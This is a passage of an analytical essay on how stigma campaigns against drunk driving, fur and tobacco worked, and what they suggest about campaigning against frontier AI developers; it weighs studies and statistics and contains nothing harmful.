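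Most of the laws that MADD sought after 1985 still concerned driving. Besides the lower blood-alcohol limit, it wanted bans on open drinks in cars and "zero tolerance" rules for drivers under 21. The clearest restriction on drinking itself was the national minimum drinking age of 21, which applied to young people whether or not they drove. MADD lobbied for that law in 1983 and 1984, while its founder, Lightner, was still in charge. So if the group did stray from its original target, it began to do so early and with her help.

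In a 1983 Gallup poll, over three-quarters of Americans favoured a drinking age of 21. When President Reagan signed the law, he cited drops of 23% to 31% in teenage driving deaths in states that had already raised the age. Grant, whose research was funded by Choose Responsibility, a group critical of that drinking age, reports that later and better-designed studies found an average reduction of 6% or 7% in deaths among the affected ages. Dang found a 47% reduction, but only in fatal crashes involving drivers under 21 who were over the legal alcohol limit for adults.

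Adult drinking did not become disgraceful. After adjusting for the ageing of the population, Dang found that Americans drank only a little less beer in the late 1990s than in 1982, and that this explained only 4% of the fall in drunk driving. Most people seem to have kept drinking and changed how they got home. This is good evidence that the stigma stayed on drunk driving, but it does not show that the narrow target caused the fall in deaths. No country ran a similar campaign against brewers for comparison.

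### How enforcement might create shame

Cowen believes that drunk driving became shameful because governments punished it. In this account, police first catch more drunk drivers, and some people stop because they fear arrest. As drunk driving becomes rarer, people who still do it stand out, and their friends and neighbours judge them more harshly. That judgment, which Cowen calls a "moral cost", deters more people and makes drunk driving rarer still. This is a general pattern in how norms change.

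The process depends on what Cowen calls conditional offenders, people who break a law only while doing so seems normal. The grandfather was one of them. He cut back after a police officer stopped him for driving suspiciously slowly, even though he passed the breath test. Persistent offenders care much less about what others think, and shame has little effect on them.

Cowen also argues that punishment should start mild. Jurors who drink and drive will not send someone else to prison for it, but they may accept a fine or a temporary driving ban. Cowen cites a study of London's Old Bailey court in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which found that abolishing the death penalty for an offence raised the chance of conviction by 16 percentage points on average. Britain increased enforcement and penalties gradually. Its police carried out 100,000 breath tests in 1971 and 800,000 in 1998,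 while the maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving rose from five years to ten in 1993 and to life in 2022. If Cowen is right, the severity of condemnation has to follow public opinion closely, because people will not enforce a penalty they think excessive.

Fear of punishment seems to reduce drunk driving, but not by much. Cowen describes a study of more than half a million drunk-driving records in Washington State, which compared drivers who tested just above the 0.08 limit with drivers who tested just below it. The two groups had drunk almost the same amount, but only those above the limit faced the full penalties. About 10% of them were later caught drunk driving again, compared with 12% of those below it. Cowen concludes that deterrence alone cannot explain most of the decline in drunk driving, and that shame must explain much of the rest.

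Cowen reports that drunk-driving deaths fell from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020 in the UK, and from around 28,000 to 11,654 in the United States. Cars also became safer over those forty years, and hospitals got better at saving people after a crash. Cowen acknowledges this but does not estimate how much it contributed to the decline.

Cowen's British figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of law and shame. Total road deaths fell from around 6,000 to 1,500, and deaths that did not involve drunk driving fell by about 72%. If drunk-driving deaths had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 410 in 2020. The actual number was 220, so law and shame could account for a reduction of nearly half. That is substantial, but it means shame explains much less of the fall than Cowen suggests. The essay says that drunk driving itself fell fivefold, but its national figures are for deaths,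 which safer cars and better hospitals also reduced.

This estimate may understate the campaigns' effect. *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States* (Tefft and Dunn, 2020) suggests that new technology made driving safer for everyone but helped sober drivers more. If that was also true in Britain, technology alone should have reduced drunk-driving deaths more slowly than other road deaths, so behaviour must have changed more than the simple comparison implies.

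### Law, demographics or stigma?

In *The Dynamics of Drinking and Driving in the U.S.* (2010), Grant tried to separate the causes of the American decline by measuring the fraction of drivers in fatal crashes between 1975 and 2004 who had been drinking. Using a fraction removes much of the effect of safer cars and better hospitals, which reduce deaths among sober drivers too. Fewer people drove after drinking, but those in the crashes who had been drinking had about as much alcohol in their blood at the end of the period as at the start.

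Seven important drunk-driving laws together explained only one-sixth of the fall in that fraction. "Social forces" explained an estimated share more than twice as large, or over a third. Demographic change accounted for part of the rest. Drum (2017), in *Drunk Driving Followup Mystery Solved*, reproduced Grant's breakdown and calculated that stigma explains about half of the decline if demographics are set aside.

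Drum equates Grant's "social forces" with stigma, but the phrase is broader. Nobody recorded how ashamed drivers felt in each state and year, so researchers can only infer stigma's effect from the part of the decline that laws and other measured causes don't explain. That part could also reflect cheaper taxis, a fashion for drinking less, or publicity about arrests. Grant's result is consistent with a large effect of stigma but doesn't measure it.

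Dang, who worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, reached a very different result with similar data. Dang modelled the chance that a driver in a fatal crash had a blood alcohol level over 0.08. The model attributed 52% of the decline in that chance between 1982 and 1998 to demographics and other outside factors, 44% to five types of state law, and 4% to lower beer consumption. The population was getting older and more women were driving, and both changes reduce drunk driving without any campaign.

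Dang's model had no term for social forces. Dang wanted to include the activity of MADD and similar groups but could not find how many chapters each state had in each year. States were passing laws while MADD was growing, so the model probably credited the laws with some of the effect of changing attitudes. Dang more or less concedes this, writing that part of the benefit assigned to the laws came from the enforcement and publicity around them. Traffic Tech, a government research bulletin, found little direct evidence of what MADD's educational work and similar programmes achieved, because few people had evaluated them.

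The small effect of law that Grant found seems to count against Cowen's theory, which starts with deterrence, unless punishment works mainly by changing what people think is normal. When newspapers across the country report that one state has begun jailing drunk drivers, people in other states may start to disapprove too, and a statistical model would count that change as a social force. This defence makes Cowen's theory hard to test, since either a large or a small effect of law would then support it. Dang also looked for the first step in Cowen's process and did not find it. Neither the number of arrests, adjusted for alcohol consumption, nor the legal use of police checkpoints had a significant relationship with drunk driving. Both measures are crude, though, because arrests also rise when more people drive drunk, and a state may permit checkpoints but seldom use them.

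### The decline stopped

Drunk driving in the United States stopped declining, although it should have kept falling if rarity creates shame and shame creates more rarity. Griffin (2021) writes that most safety groups would date the stall to the mid-1990s. Drivers over the 0.08 limit made up 35% of drivers in fatal crashes in 1982 and 20% in 1997, according to Dang, and still made up 20% in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). Dunn and Tefft, in *Drinking-and-driving in the United States*, used a different method and found that the decline lasted until 2007 before reaching a plateau.

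Dang, who doesn't mention shame, says drunk driving plateaued because most states had passed most of the laws by 1997 and the population had stopped changing in ways that reduced it. Another possible explanation, from Cowen's theory, is that the conditional offenders had quit and the persistent ones remained. The evidence for that is mixed. In 2024, 68% of drunk-driving deaths happened in crashes where a driver was at 0.15 or above, nearly twice the legal limit, which suggests a group of heavy drinkers. But if lighter drinkers had been the first to stop, the average drinking driver should have become drunker over time, and Grant found no such change up to 2004. Only 6% of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had been convicted of drunk driving in the previous five years.

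Drum wants a new campaign to stigmatize drunk driving even more. That might work, but drunk driving was already about as disreputable as an ordinary crime can be, and it still killed over 10,000 Americans a year.

Despite forty years of disapproval, drunk-driving deaths then rose sharply, from 10,196 in 2019 to 13,599 in 2021 and 13,458 in 2022, by NHTSA's count. They fell to 11,904 in 2024, still 17% above 2019, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. Drunk drivers also made up a larger share of the drivers killed in cars and light trucks, at 31% in 2022 compared with 28% in 2019. *Factors associated with alcohol-impaired driver crash deaths in the United States, 2018-2022* links the deaths of very drunk drivers to police staffing and to adults' mental health. These are only associations, but they fit Cowen's view that shame needs enforcement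 behind it.

### What a driver can do and a frontier developer cannot

Drivers can easily obey the norm against drunk driving by taking a taxi, or by having soft drinks when it is their turn to drive. They keep their cars, friends and jobs. A frontier developer that stopped training more capable models would give up its main business. Its investors paid for those models, and its staff joined to build them. Such a company has far more reason than a driver to resist the stigma and to look for people who reject it.

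Brewers helped the campaign against drunk driving because nobody was asking them to stop brewing. Campaigners could try the same approach with AI by condemning something developers can stop doing and still stay in business, such as releasing models without outside safety tests. Companies that already pay for such tests might support the campaign, since it would embarrass their less careful rivals. But it would not satisfy people who think that building the models is itself the danger, because developers could still build them.

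Cowen's process also starts with the police. Drunk driving had been illegal for decades when campaigners tried to make it shameful, and each arrest showed the neighbours that the authorities took it seriously. Training a frontier model is legal, so advocates who want to stigmatize it would have to create the shame first, without arrests or a legal limit to show people where wrongdoing begins.

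## What did anti-fur activism achieve, and why did fur sales recover for a time?

Fur was legal when campaigners began to shame people for wearing it, so in that respect it is closer to frontier AI than drunk driving is. Fur sales collapsed around 1990, then recovered until world production peaked in about 2014. Sales have since fallen again, and farmers now kill about 85% fewer animals for fur. These dates don't fit well with campaigners' usual explanation, which is that their pressure caused the falls and a lack of it allowed the recovery.

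### From the trap to the wearer

Until the mid-1980s, campaigners mostly attacked the ways hunters obtained fur, such as steel leghold traps and the clubbing of seals off Atlantic Canada. They had some success, as sales of trapped fur fell after 1981 and the Canadian offshore seal hunt stopped for ten years after 1984. But according to *Why fur sales soared* (2000), an editorial in the American animal protection newspaper Animal People, total demand kept rising because farmed fur was taking over more than three-quarters of the US market. The campaigners' target was so narrow that the trade could avoid it by selling farmed mink to shoppers who hated traps.

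From late 1986 the message became "Don't wear fur". In 1988 the Humane Society of the United States ran a campaign called "The Shame of Fur", which showed photographs of women in fur coats hiding their faces. In Britain, the group Lynx put up posters of a woman in a fur coat beside a bloodstained fox, with the words "Rich bitch. Poor bitch." Some British women stopped wearing their furs in public for fear of humiliation. According to government figures, sales by Britain's biggest fur traders fell from £80 million in 1984 to £47 million in 1987, and were £11 million in the first half of 1989. The traders blamed mild winters and changing fashions.

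American fur sales were $1.85 billion in 1988 and then collapsed too. But they rose 30% in 1999, to $1.57 billion, and Animal People blamed the animal groups for the recovery. The Humane Society had all but dropped its "The Shame of Fur" campaign after the collapse, and other groups kept repeating the same annual march. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) had hired supermodels to say they would rather go naked than wear fur, and one of them, Naomi Campbell, later modelled fur again.

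Shame may have been less persuasive than the editorial assumed. Green and Bellotti (2003), in *Attitudes and Behaviors Relating to Fur*, tested anti-fur adverts on four focus groups of women in New York and Washington. All four groups rejected an advert that told readers they should be ashamed to wear fur. Even women who strongly objected to wearing fur themselves said others had a right to choose, and the fur owners who showed the most guilt criticized the advert most passionately. This doesn't prove that shame fails, since people can resent a message and still stop wearing fur. But the campaign had to win over women like these, and the advert made them defensive.

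The women also objected much less to fur trim. They noticed full fur coats and associated them with wealth and excess, but many assumed that a furry collar was fake or made from scraps. In a telephone survey of about 600 women for the same study, 38% said they were more likely to buy a garment with fur trim and 21% a full fur. The industry paid young designers to work with fur and promoted trim, which let customers keep buying fur in a form that attracted little stigma.

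### Did protest move the numbers?

In 2019 Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the history of protest with the number of mink killed each year and found that the two did not match. Mink farming grew rapidly through the 1980s even as protests mounted. Most of its decline came between 1989 and 1993, when protest did not increase much, and it grew rapidly again through the 2000s while protests intensified. By 2015 farmers were killing more than 100 million mink a year, over three times as many as in 1991, when a *New York Times* headline described the industry as shrinking "with no end in sight".

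Bollard thinks economics explains the turning points better. During the slump of 1989–93, the Soviet Union, then the biggest fur producer, was collapsing, and a financial crisis was hurting demand elsewhere. The recovery began around the time China joined the World Trade Organization, which helped China become the largest fur exporter. Its growing wealth later made it the largest consumer as well. When sales fell again after 2014, Russia was in recession and President Xi Jinping was running an anti-corruption campaign in China, which gave officials and businesspeople reason to avoid looking extravagant.

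This is a strong objection to the claim that protest drove world production, but a weaker one to the claim that it changed demand in particular countries. British sales had fallen by about 40% by 1987, two years before world production turned down and four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Stigma could have ruined the trade in London while buyers elsewhere more than made up for the loss. Bollard also relies on events that happened at the same time, while criticizing activists for using that kind of evidence. And protest may take years to affect what people buy, so a year-by-year comparison could miss its effect.

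Bollard does credit activists with more success among companies than among the public. Three decades of campaigning had barely changed American opinion, and most Americans still considered fur morally acceptable. But in one decade, campaigners who focused on companies had won pledges from 1,017 retailers and designers to stop using fur. Bollard thought these pledges were beginning to reduce demand, even in China, and noted that the industry seemed especially worried about losing designers such as Donatella Versace, whom the rest of the fashion business copies.

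The industry has shrunk much further since then. *Global fur production has collapsed* (Torrella, 2025) reports that farmers killed over 140 million mink, foxes, chinchillas and raccoon dogs in 2014 and 20.5 million in 2024. An advocacy group compiled these figures from government and industry data. China's production fell from 87 million pelts in 2014 to 10 million in 2023, according to Humane Society International's *Alarming animal suffering and zoonotic disease risk exposed on fur farms*. *The Fur Industry Is a Dying Industry* (Schowe, 2025) cites US government data showing that American farmers produced about 771,200 mink pelts in 2024, 19% fewer than the year before.

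Much of the fur trade's decline had little to do with shame. During the Covid pandemic, the Danish government ordered the killing of 15 million mink because it feared they would spread a mutated virus, according to Sweden Herald's *Denmark to End Mink Farming by 2029 After Pandemic Cull* (2026). Mink production in the European Union fell from 18 million pelts in 2020 to 7.5 million in 2022. China's exports of fur clothing dropped by 61% between 2019 and 2022, and sales to Russia fell especially sharply, according to Faunalytics' *Why The Fur Trade Is Declining In China*.

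Nobody has separated the effects of activism from those of disease and lost trade. But activists may have done more to make the latest slump hard to reverse than to cause it. After the first slump, the industry could pay designers to bring fur back. Now most of the big fashion brands have publicly promised not to use it, so a recovery would have to happen without them.

### Why a magazine mattered more than a protest

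Designers were hard to shame. Many saw fur as proof of craftsmanship and thought artists should not take moral instruction from outsiders. After protesters disrupted a Jean Paul Gaultier show in 2009, Gaultier called them violent and said, "I will continue to do fur, I love doing fur."

Yet designers did give up fur. In *Gatekeeping and the Use of Contested Practices in Creative Industries*, Godart, Hsu and Negro (2023) followed 670 fashion houses through the shows in Paris, Milan, London and New York from 2000 to 2018. Over half of the houses used fur at some point, but the share using it fell fairly steadily after 2011. The researchers thought a gatekeeper might explain the change, meaning a critic, editor or other judge who influences which producers win the public's attention and respect. In high fashion the leading gatekeeper was *Vogue*, whose editors reviewed every collection at these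 shows.

Godart and colleagues searched the reviews for 35 words and phrases about ethics, such as "cruel", "vegan" and "animal rights". They compared how common this language was in one year with designers' use of fur in the next. When *Vogue* used more moral language, designers became less likely to use fur, and the most prestigious houses changed the most. As moral language rose from its lowest level to its highest, the estimated chance of using fur in a given year fell from 38% to 16% for a high-status house and from 28% to 20% for a low-status one. Other houses also tended to drop fur after the prestigious ones had.

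Protest on its own had no detectable effect, but some activism seemed to work once *Vogue* was raising the issue. The researchers separated conventional methods, such as petitions, adverts, letters and lawsuits, from disruptive ones, such as boycotts, rallies, runway invasions and attacks on people or buildings. When *Vogue* used an average amount of moral language, each additional conventional action was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance that a fashion house would use fur. When moral language was more common than average, the fall was about two points. Disruptive actions made no significant difference, however much moral language *Vogue* used.

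These results are less certain than they look. Many other things changed during the years when *Vogue*'s moral language rose, and although the researchers allowed for a steady trend over time, they could not rule out every other cause. The finding about prestigious houses was no longer statistically significant when they compared each house only with itself in other years. Their record of who used fur also came from *Vogue*'s own reviews, so if reviewers became uneasy about fur and stopped mentioning it, the data would wrongly show designers abandoning it.

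The explanation is still plausible. A designer could dismiss a protester as someone who knew nothing about clothes, but not an editor who had praised the designer's work for years. Nicolas Ghesquière, then at the fashion house Balenciaga, said that designers were lying if they denied wondering whether Anna Wintour, the editor of *Vogue*, would like a collection. When such an editor treats fur as an embarrassment, designers hear that it's out of fashion as well as wrong. If they keep using it, they risk losing the approval their standing depends on, and prestigious houses have the most of it to lose.

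However, gatekeepers rarely reach the whole market. According to a UC Davis summary of the research, worldwide fur sales had levelled off instead of falling because mass-market brands kept using fur after luxury houses began to drop it.

### Pledges first, bans later

Giorgio Armani gave up fur in 2016, and Gucci, Versace, Prada, Michael Kors and Burberry followed within a few years. Campaigners had become less theatrical by then. In the 1990s, a PETA activist dropped a dead raccoon on Vogue editor Anna Wintour's plate in a New York restaurant. PETA has since found that private talks work better, according to The Star's *Faux real?* (2025). PETA also buys shares in fashion companies so that it can question their executives at annual meetings.

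PJ Smith, who spent over 15 years persuading companies to drop fur, describes a typical meeting in *We're Witnessing the End to Fur in Fashion* (2025). Executives conceded that fur was cruel but needed approval from several departments. Diane von Furstenberg, who then led the American designers' trade association, told Smith about a fur coat her mother had bought after surviving Auschwitz, and Smith expected a refusal. But von Furstenberg was also troubled by how farmers treated the animals and agreed to stop using fur.

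In October 2025 Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue*, announced that its magazines would no longer feature new animal fur, after activists had held more than a hundred protests in nine months, some outside editors' homes, as Cyprus Mail's *Is it a turning point, or another fashion fad?* (2025) reports. Hearst, which owns *Elle* and *Harper's Bazaar* in the United States, followed after protests at its headquarters. These victories suggest that disruption can work. But most big brands had already given up fur by the time activists shifted their pressure from designers to publishers, so the publishers had little to lose by agreeing.

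National bans also tended to arrive once the industry was weak. According to Humane World for Animals' *No, fur is not coming back in fashion*, 22 countries have banned fur farming. Poland's ban was costly because the country had once been the world's second-largest producer. Bulgaria's parliament, by contrast, voted 173 to 0 for a ban in November 2026, after the country's last fur farm had closed in early 2025 (HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming*).

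The European Union has found it harder to agree on a ban. More than 1.5 million people signed a petition for an EU-wide ban on fur farms and the sale of farmed fur, and the European Commission promised an answer by March 2026 but missed that date. *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that a leaked draft favoured better welfare rules over a ban. By late September the Commission had still not announced a decision, according to Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026).

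Meanwhile, in 2025, the EU listed the American mink as an invasive species, for reasons unrelated to cruelty. The listing makes keeping the animals illegal from August 2027, with a two-year transition. Governments can ask for exemptions, and Finland and Poland earlier obtained 30-year permits for raccoon dogs this way. Denmark had planned to apply for one, but its new government decided against it in October 2026, when the country had seven mink farms left, according to the Danish nature and animal welfare ministry's statement *Danmark søger ikke om en særordning for mink* (Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd, 2026).

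Bollard argues that bans on fur farming achieve little, because shops can import fur, and that campaigners should seek bans on sales instead. After the EU banned the sale of seal fur in 2009, the number of seals killed each year in Canada fell by about two-thirds, to under 100,000. So far, Israel, California and 16 American cities have banned fur sales.

Even so, the fur look has returned to the runway. Humane World for Animals says that designers are using fake fur and shearling, which is sheepskin with the wool left on, and that some people are wearing second-hand furs. As a campaign group, it has an interest in playing down a revival, but production figures up to 2024 show no sign of one. The look may still weaken the stigma, because people who can't tell a real fur coat from a fake one don't know whom to disapprove of.

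### Intimidation, arson and the laws that followed

Some activists used fear as well as shame. In Britain in the 1980s, militants bombed shops that sold fur. In the United States, women in fur coats worried about strangers accosting them in the street, and activists burned fur shops and released mink from farms. Animal People objected that released mink usually starved unless someone promptly recaptured or killed them, and that arson made everyone who opposed fur look like part of a fringe. The second objection has support from later experiments on extreme protest.

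These attacks also gave animal businesses an argument for special legal protection. The Animal Liberation Front, a loose network of activists who broke into laboratories and farms, set fires at university mink research facilities in Oregon and Michigan in 1991 and 1992. Later in 1992, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act. It made it a federal crime to physically disrupt an animal business or laboratory by stealing or damaging its property, with much longer sentences if anyone was hurt or killed. Prosecutors later used the act against two men who had released thousands of mink from Midwestern farms.

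Activists then began pressuring companies that the 1992 Act did not clearly protect. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty wanted to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals. The group targeted Huntingdon's insurers, bankers and suppliers, and activists turned up at their employees' homes. A jury convicted six of the campaigners under the 1992 Act in March 2006. That November, Congress replaced it with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which also protects people and companies connected with an animal business and names furriers among the businesses it covers. The new law makes it a crime to use threats, vandalism or harassment to make someone reasonably fear death or serious injury. It exempts peaceful picketing, but civil liberties groups objected that the word "terrorism" would scare lawful protesters too.

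Miller's account of AI stigma depends on the same kinds of company, banks and suppliers, deserting AI laboratories. They would still be free to leave out of disgust. But if activists frightened them into leaving, the AI industry could ask Congress for a similar law, and it has more money for lobbying than mink farmers had.

### A luxury with substitutes

A fashion house that gives up fur can sell a fake fur coat to the same customer. Armani and Michael Kors both mentioned better fake fur when they stopped using real fur. A company that relies on a frontier model to write software has no easy replacement. An older or smaller model might be good enough for some of the work, but the company would fall behind competitors that kept using the best models.

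People also wear fur in public, where strangers can disapprove of it, whereas most people use chatbots in private, so shaming individual users would be harder with AI. Campaigners could more easily copy the use of public pledges by institutions. A university or publisher could promise not to buy from frontier developers, as Condé Nast promised not to show fur, and campaigners could check whether the institution kept its promise.

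Campaigners might also seek support from people whose approval carries weight in AI, as *Vogue*'s does in fashion, such as senior scientists and the professors who advise students on where to work. Researchers at frontier developers probably care more about these people's opinion than about a crowd outside the office. But the professors would have less power over the companies themselves, because a model that writes good software earns money whatever professors think of its maker, whereas a coat is worth more when influential editors admire it.

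The recovery of fur sales in the 2000s is the most discouraging part of this history. Fur lost prestige in the West, but demand then grew in China, where the stigma was weak, and mink were no better off when farms moved. If stigma slowed AI development in the United States while developers elsewhere carried on, people who fear a worldwide catastrophe would be little safer. Frontier developers would find it harder to move than mink farmers did, because they need scarce chips and researchers as well as customers. This difficulty might give campaigners time to spread the stigma abroad, but anti-fur campaigners had decades to do so and world production still tripled.

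## Can campaigners control how strong the stigma becomes?

Animal People's editorial blamed anti-fur groups for easing off once sales had collapsed, after which fur came back. Miller feared the opposite mistake, a stigma so strong that people attack AI researchers. To avoid both, campaigners would have to control exposure, meaning how much condemnation reaches an audience, and severity, meaning what people do once they disapprove. A group with enough money can buy exposure as television time, but campaigners can't choose whether someone who disapproves makes a joke at dinner or refuses to rent an engineer a flat.

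### Buying exposure

The best evidence that campaigners can control exposure comes from "truth", the American campaign that piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters. The American Legacy Foundation, a charity created by the 1998 tobacco settlement, took the campaign nationwide in February 2000. Cigarette companies financed the adverts because the settlement required them to pay $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million a year for the next four years.

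Advertisers measure exposure in gross rating points, calculated by multiplying the percentage of an audience that sees an advert by the number of times they see it. If every teenager in a city sees an advert once, that is 100 points.

In *Evidence of a Dose–Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, Farrelly and colleagues (2005) tested whether smoking fell further in places that received more of the adverts. Some places received much more advertising than others because the foundation advertised on cable channels, and the share of homes watching cable varied substantially between local television markets, according to Slater's review of the evidence, *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*. The researchers combined records of how much advertising each of the country's 210 markets received with a national survey that asks about 50,000 students in grades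 8, 10 and 12 every spring whether they have smoked in the past 30 days. Students who answered between 1997 and 1999 had seen none of the adverts and served as a comparison group.

Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the national truth® campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates prevention programmes. A follow-up by Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, used yearly interviews with 8,904 adolescents from 1997 to 2004. An extra 10,000 rating points, or about 100 viewings for the average young person, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke.

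Slater gives the effect in the 2005 study as about 6%, a much lower figure for the same result. Slater starts from a smoking rate of 25.8% and attributes 1.64 percentage points of the fall to the campaign, which is 21% of the fall and 6% of the original rate. The 6% figure gives a better idea of how much the adverts changed teenagers' behaviour.

Because the researchers did not assign the adverts at random, places with more cable viewers may have differed in other ways. They adjusted for income, education, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, which removes the most obvious alternative explanations. Slater also points out that the evaluators had close ties to the campaign. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) partly confirmed the result in *Examining Truth and State-Sponsored Media Campaigns as a Means of Decreasing Youth Smoking*. They studied 2000 to 2015 and found less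 smoking among 8th and 12th graders with high exposure than among those with low exposure. But they credit the state governments' campaigns specifically, so the case for anti-smoking adverts in general is stronger than the case for "truth".

Exposure to anti-smoking adverts also seems to have worsened teenagers' views of the tobacco industry. *The theory of 'truth'* (2005) reports on telephone surveys of 16,000 teenagers before the 'truth' campaign began and 8 and 15 months after. Those in markets with more advertising had more negative attitudes towards the industry. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, high-risk teenagers who remembered many of the adverts had 29% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to smoke than those who remembered few. The increase was smaller for those with medium recall. Memory is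 a poor measure of exposure, because teenagers who already dislike the companies may pay more attention to adverts attacking them. The comparison between markets avoids this problem and has a similar result.

### Turning it up and down

More advertising had more effect, but nobody has established how much more. In 2000, a few months after the campaign's launch, Farrelly and colleagues detected little change in smoking. By 2001 the effect was statistically significant. Over the whole period they reported an odds ratio of 0.78, so the odds of smoking fell by 22% for each additional unit of exposure. A single ratio describes an average, so it can't show when further adverts stop reducing smoking.

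Slater expects returns to diminish, because the teenagers who are easiest to persuade hear the message early and the rest grow used to it. In an experiment with 2,194 students in California, attacks on the tobacco industry had no significant effect on intentions to smoke. The state had been running adverts with this message since 1990, and the researchers suspected that it had worn out. But a campaign aimed at people aged 12 to 16 gets an entirely new audience every five years. Slater acknowledges that there are hardly any hard data on how these effects balance out, so campaigners can buy more exposure but can't know how much it will achieve.

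Reducing exposure is easier to study, because Florida did it when it ended its own "truth" campaign, which had begun in 1998. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six surveys from the campaign years with surveys in 2004 and 2006. Youth smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. The effect of the adverts therefore lasted a few years after they ended and then faded, at least in older teenagers.

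A campaign's effect may fade within a year or two. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) followed students after they left school and found that exposure to the campaigns at 18 had no detectable relationship with starting to smoke one or two years later. However, the study had exposure figures only for television, and young people were moving online.

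These findings are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to be able to reverse a campaign's effects, but they concern smoking, and nobody tracked the tobacco companies' reputations in the same way.

Even here the foundation controlled only its own adverts, and the target of a campaign can buy exposure too. Tobacco companies spent $8.24 billion on advertising and promotion in 1999, over 30 times what the settlement provided for public education that year. Slater reports that teenagers who had seen more of Philip Morris's youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", were more likely to say they intended to smoke, and that the campaign sometimes improved their opinion of the industry.

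### A contract against vilification

The tobacco companies had tried to limit what the foundation could do with their money. The settlement barred it from using its advertising for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, but defined neither term. Written limits on how harshly a campaign may condemn an industry are rare, and the two sides went to court over what this one meant.

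In early 2002 Lorillard, the country's fourth-largest tobacco company, threatened to sue the foundation. The foundation sued first in a Delaware court, hoping to head off the case, California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads* reported. Lorillard then filed its own suit, accusing the foundation of "a campaign of offensive statements", according to California Healthline's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. Sues Foundation Over ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign*.

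Lorillard picked out four adverts. In one, two young people park a wood chipper outside a tobacco company's offices and use megaphones to offer it to the staff for getting rid of embarrassing reports. In another, activists try to deliver a lie detector to the marketing department. In a radio advert, a dog walker phones Lorillard to sell it dog urine, because both urine and cigarettes contain urea. The fourth is the closest to what critics of AI companies have in mind. Young people drive a van through a rich suburb at night, looking for tobacco executives, while a soothing voice from the loudspeakers tells residents that selling a deadly product makes them uncomfortable and that they will look for a new job tomorrow.

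The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in July 2006. Lorillard had argued that vilification covered anything that would "disparage, depreciate or lower the standing of tobacco companies". Under that definition, any advert that successfully stigmatized the industry would have broken the contract. The judges held that vilification ordinarily meant a denunciation "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous", and that none of the adverts met that definition. Lorillard did not dispute the facts in them. The reports existed, tobacco did kill more than a thousand Americans a day, and a company had said that nicotine was not addictive and later said that it was. The judges also found the tone friendly, but they took the young people's offers of help rather literally. Viewers would not have thought that the activists' offer to sell a wood chipper was sincere.

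So the limit applied to falsehood and abuse, but it did not restrict how much true, polite accusations could damage a company's reputation.

The same case shows how easily a campaign's audience can end up deciding how harsh its messages are. The foundation's website offered visitors a form letter to tobacco company employees, with blanks to fill in. The site warned visitors not to use profanity or harass anyone, but some filled the blanks with profanity anyway. Many of the messages employees read were malevolent. A lower court found that the emails were personal attacks but too minor to justify a remedy, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. Lorillard blocked the messages with a filter that cost less than $1,000, and the foundation removed the form.

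The foundation was partly to blame, because its template ended by asking the Lord to have mercy on the executive, in a phrase that included the word "pathetic". But it had controlled the content of its adverts, which survived four years of litigation, and it lost control of the language only after it asked the public to join in.

Winning in court did not restore the campaign's ability to buy exposure, either. The companies' compulsory payments for it had ended in 2003, and Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the lawsuit and funding cuts had both hampered the campaign.

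### Why a small push can have a huge effect

Public condemnation spreads partly because people copy one another. An engineer who privately thinks a job at a frontier developer is wrong may turn it down only after several classmates have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why this makes the outcome hard to predict, even for someone who knows a lot about the people involved.

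Granovetter imagined 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. The riot grows this way until all 100 have joined.

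If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would join in. The average threshold would be only 0.01 higher, so a pollster who interviewed both crowds beforehand would have found them almost identical.

This example is artificially delicate, but the problem is more general. Let *r* be the share of people taking part, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* take part now, *F*(*r*) will take part in the next round, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 people out of 100. When their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, was about 12.2, the process stopped at around six people. With a slightly wider spread, it continued until nearly everyone had joined. If an audience were near that point, one more advert could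 produce either no visible response or a mass boycott.

Unlike the people in Granovetter's crowd, real people mostly watch their friends and colleagues, and they change their minds about what would make them join in. So the model shows that small causes can have huge effects, but not how often this happens.

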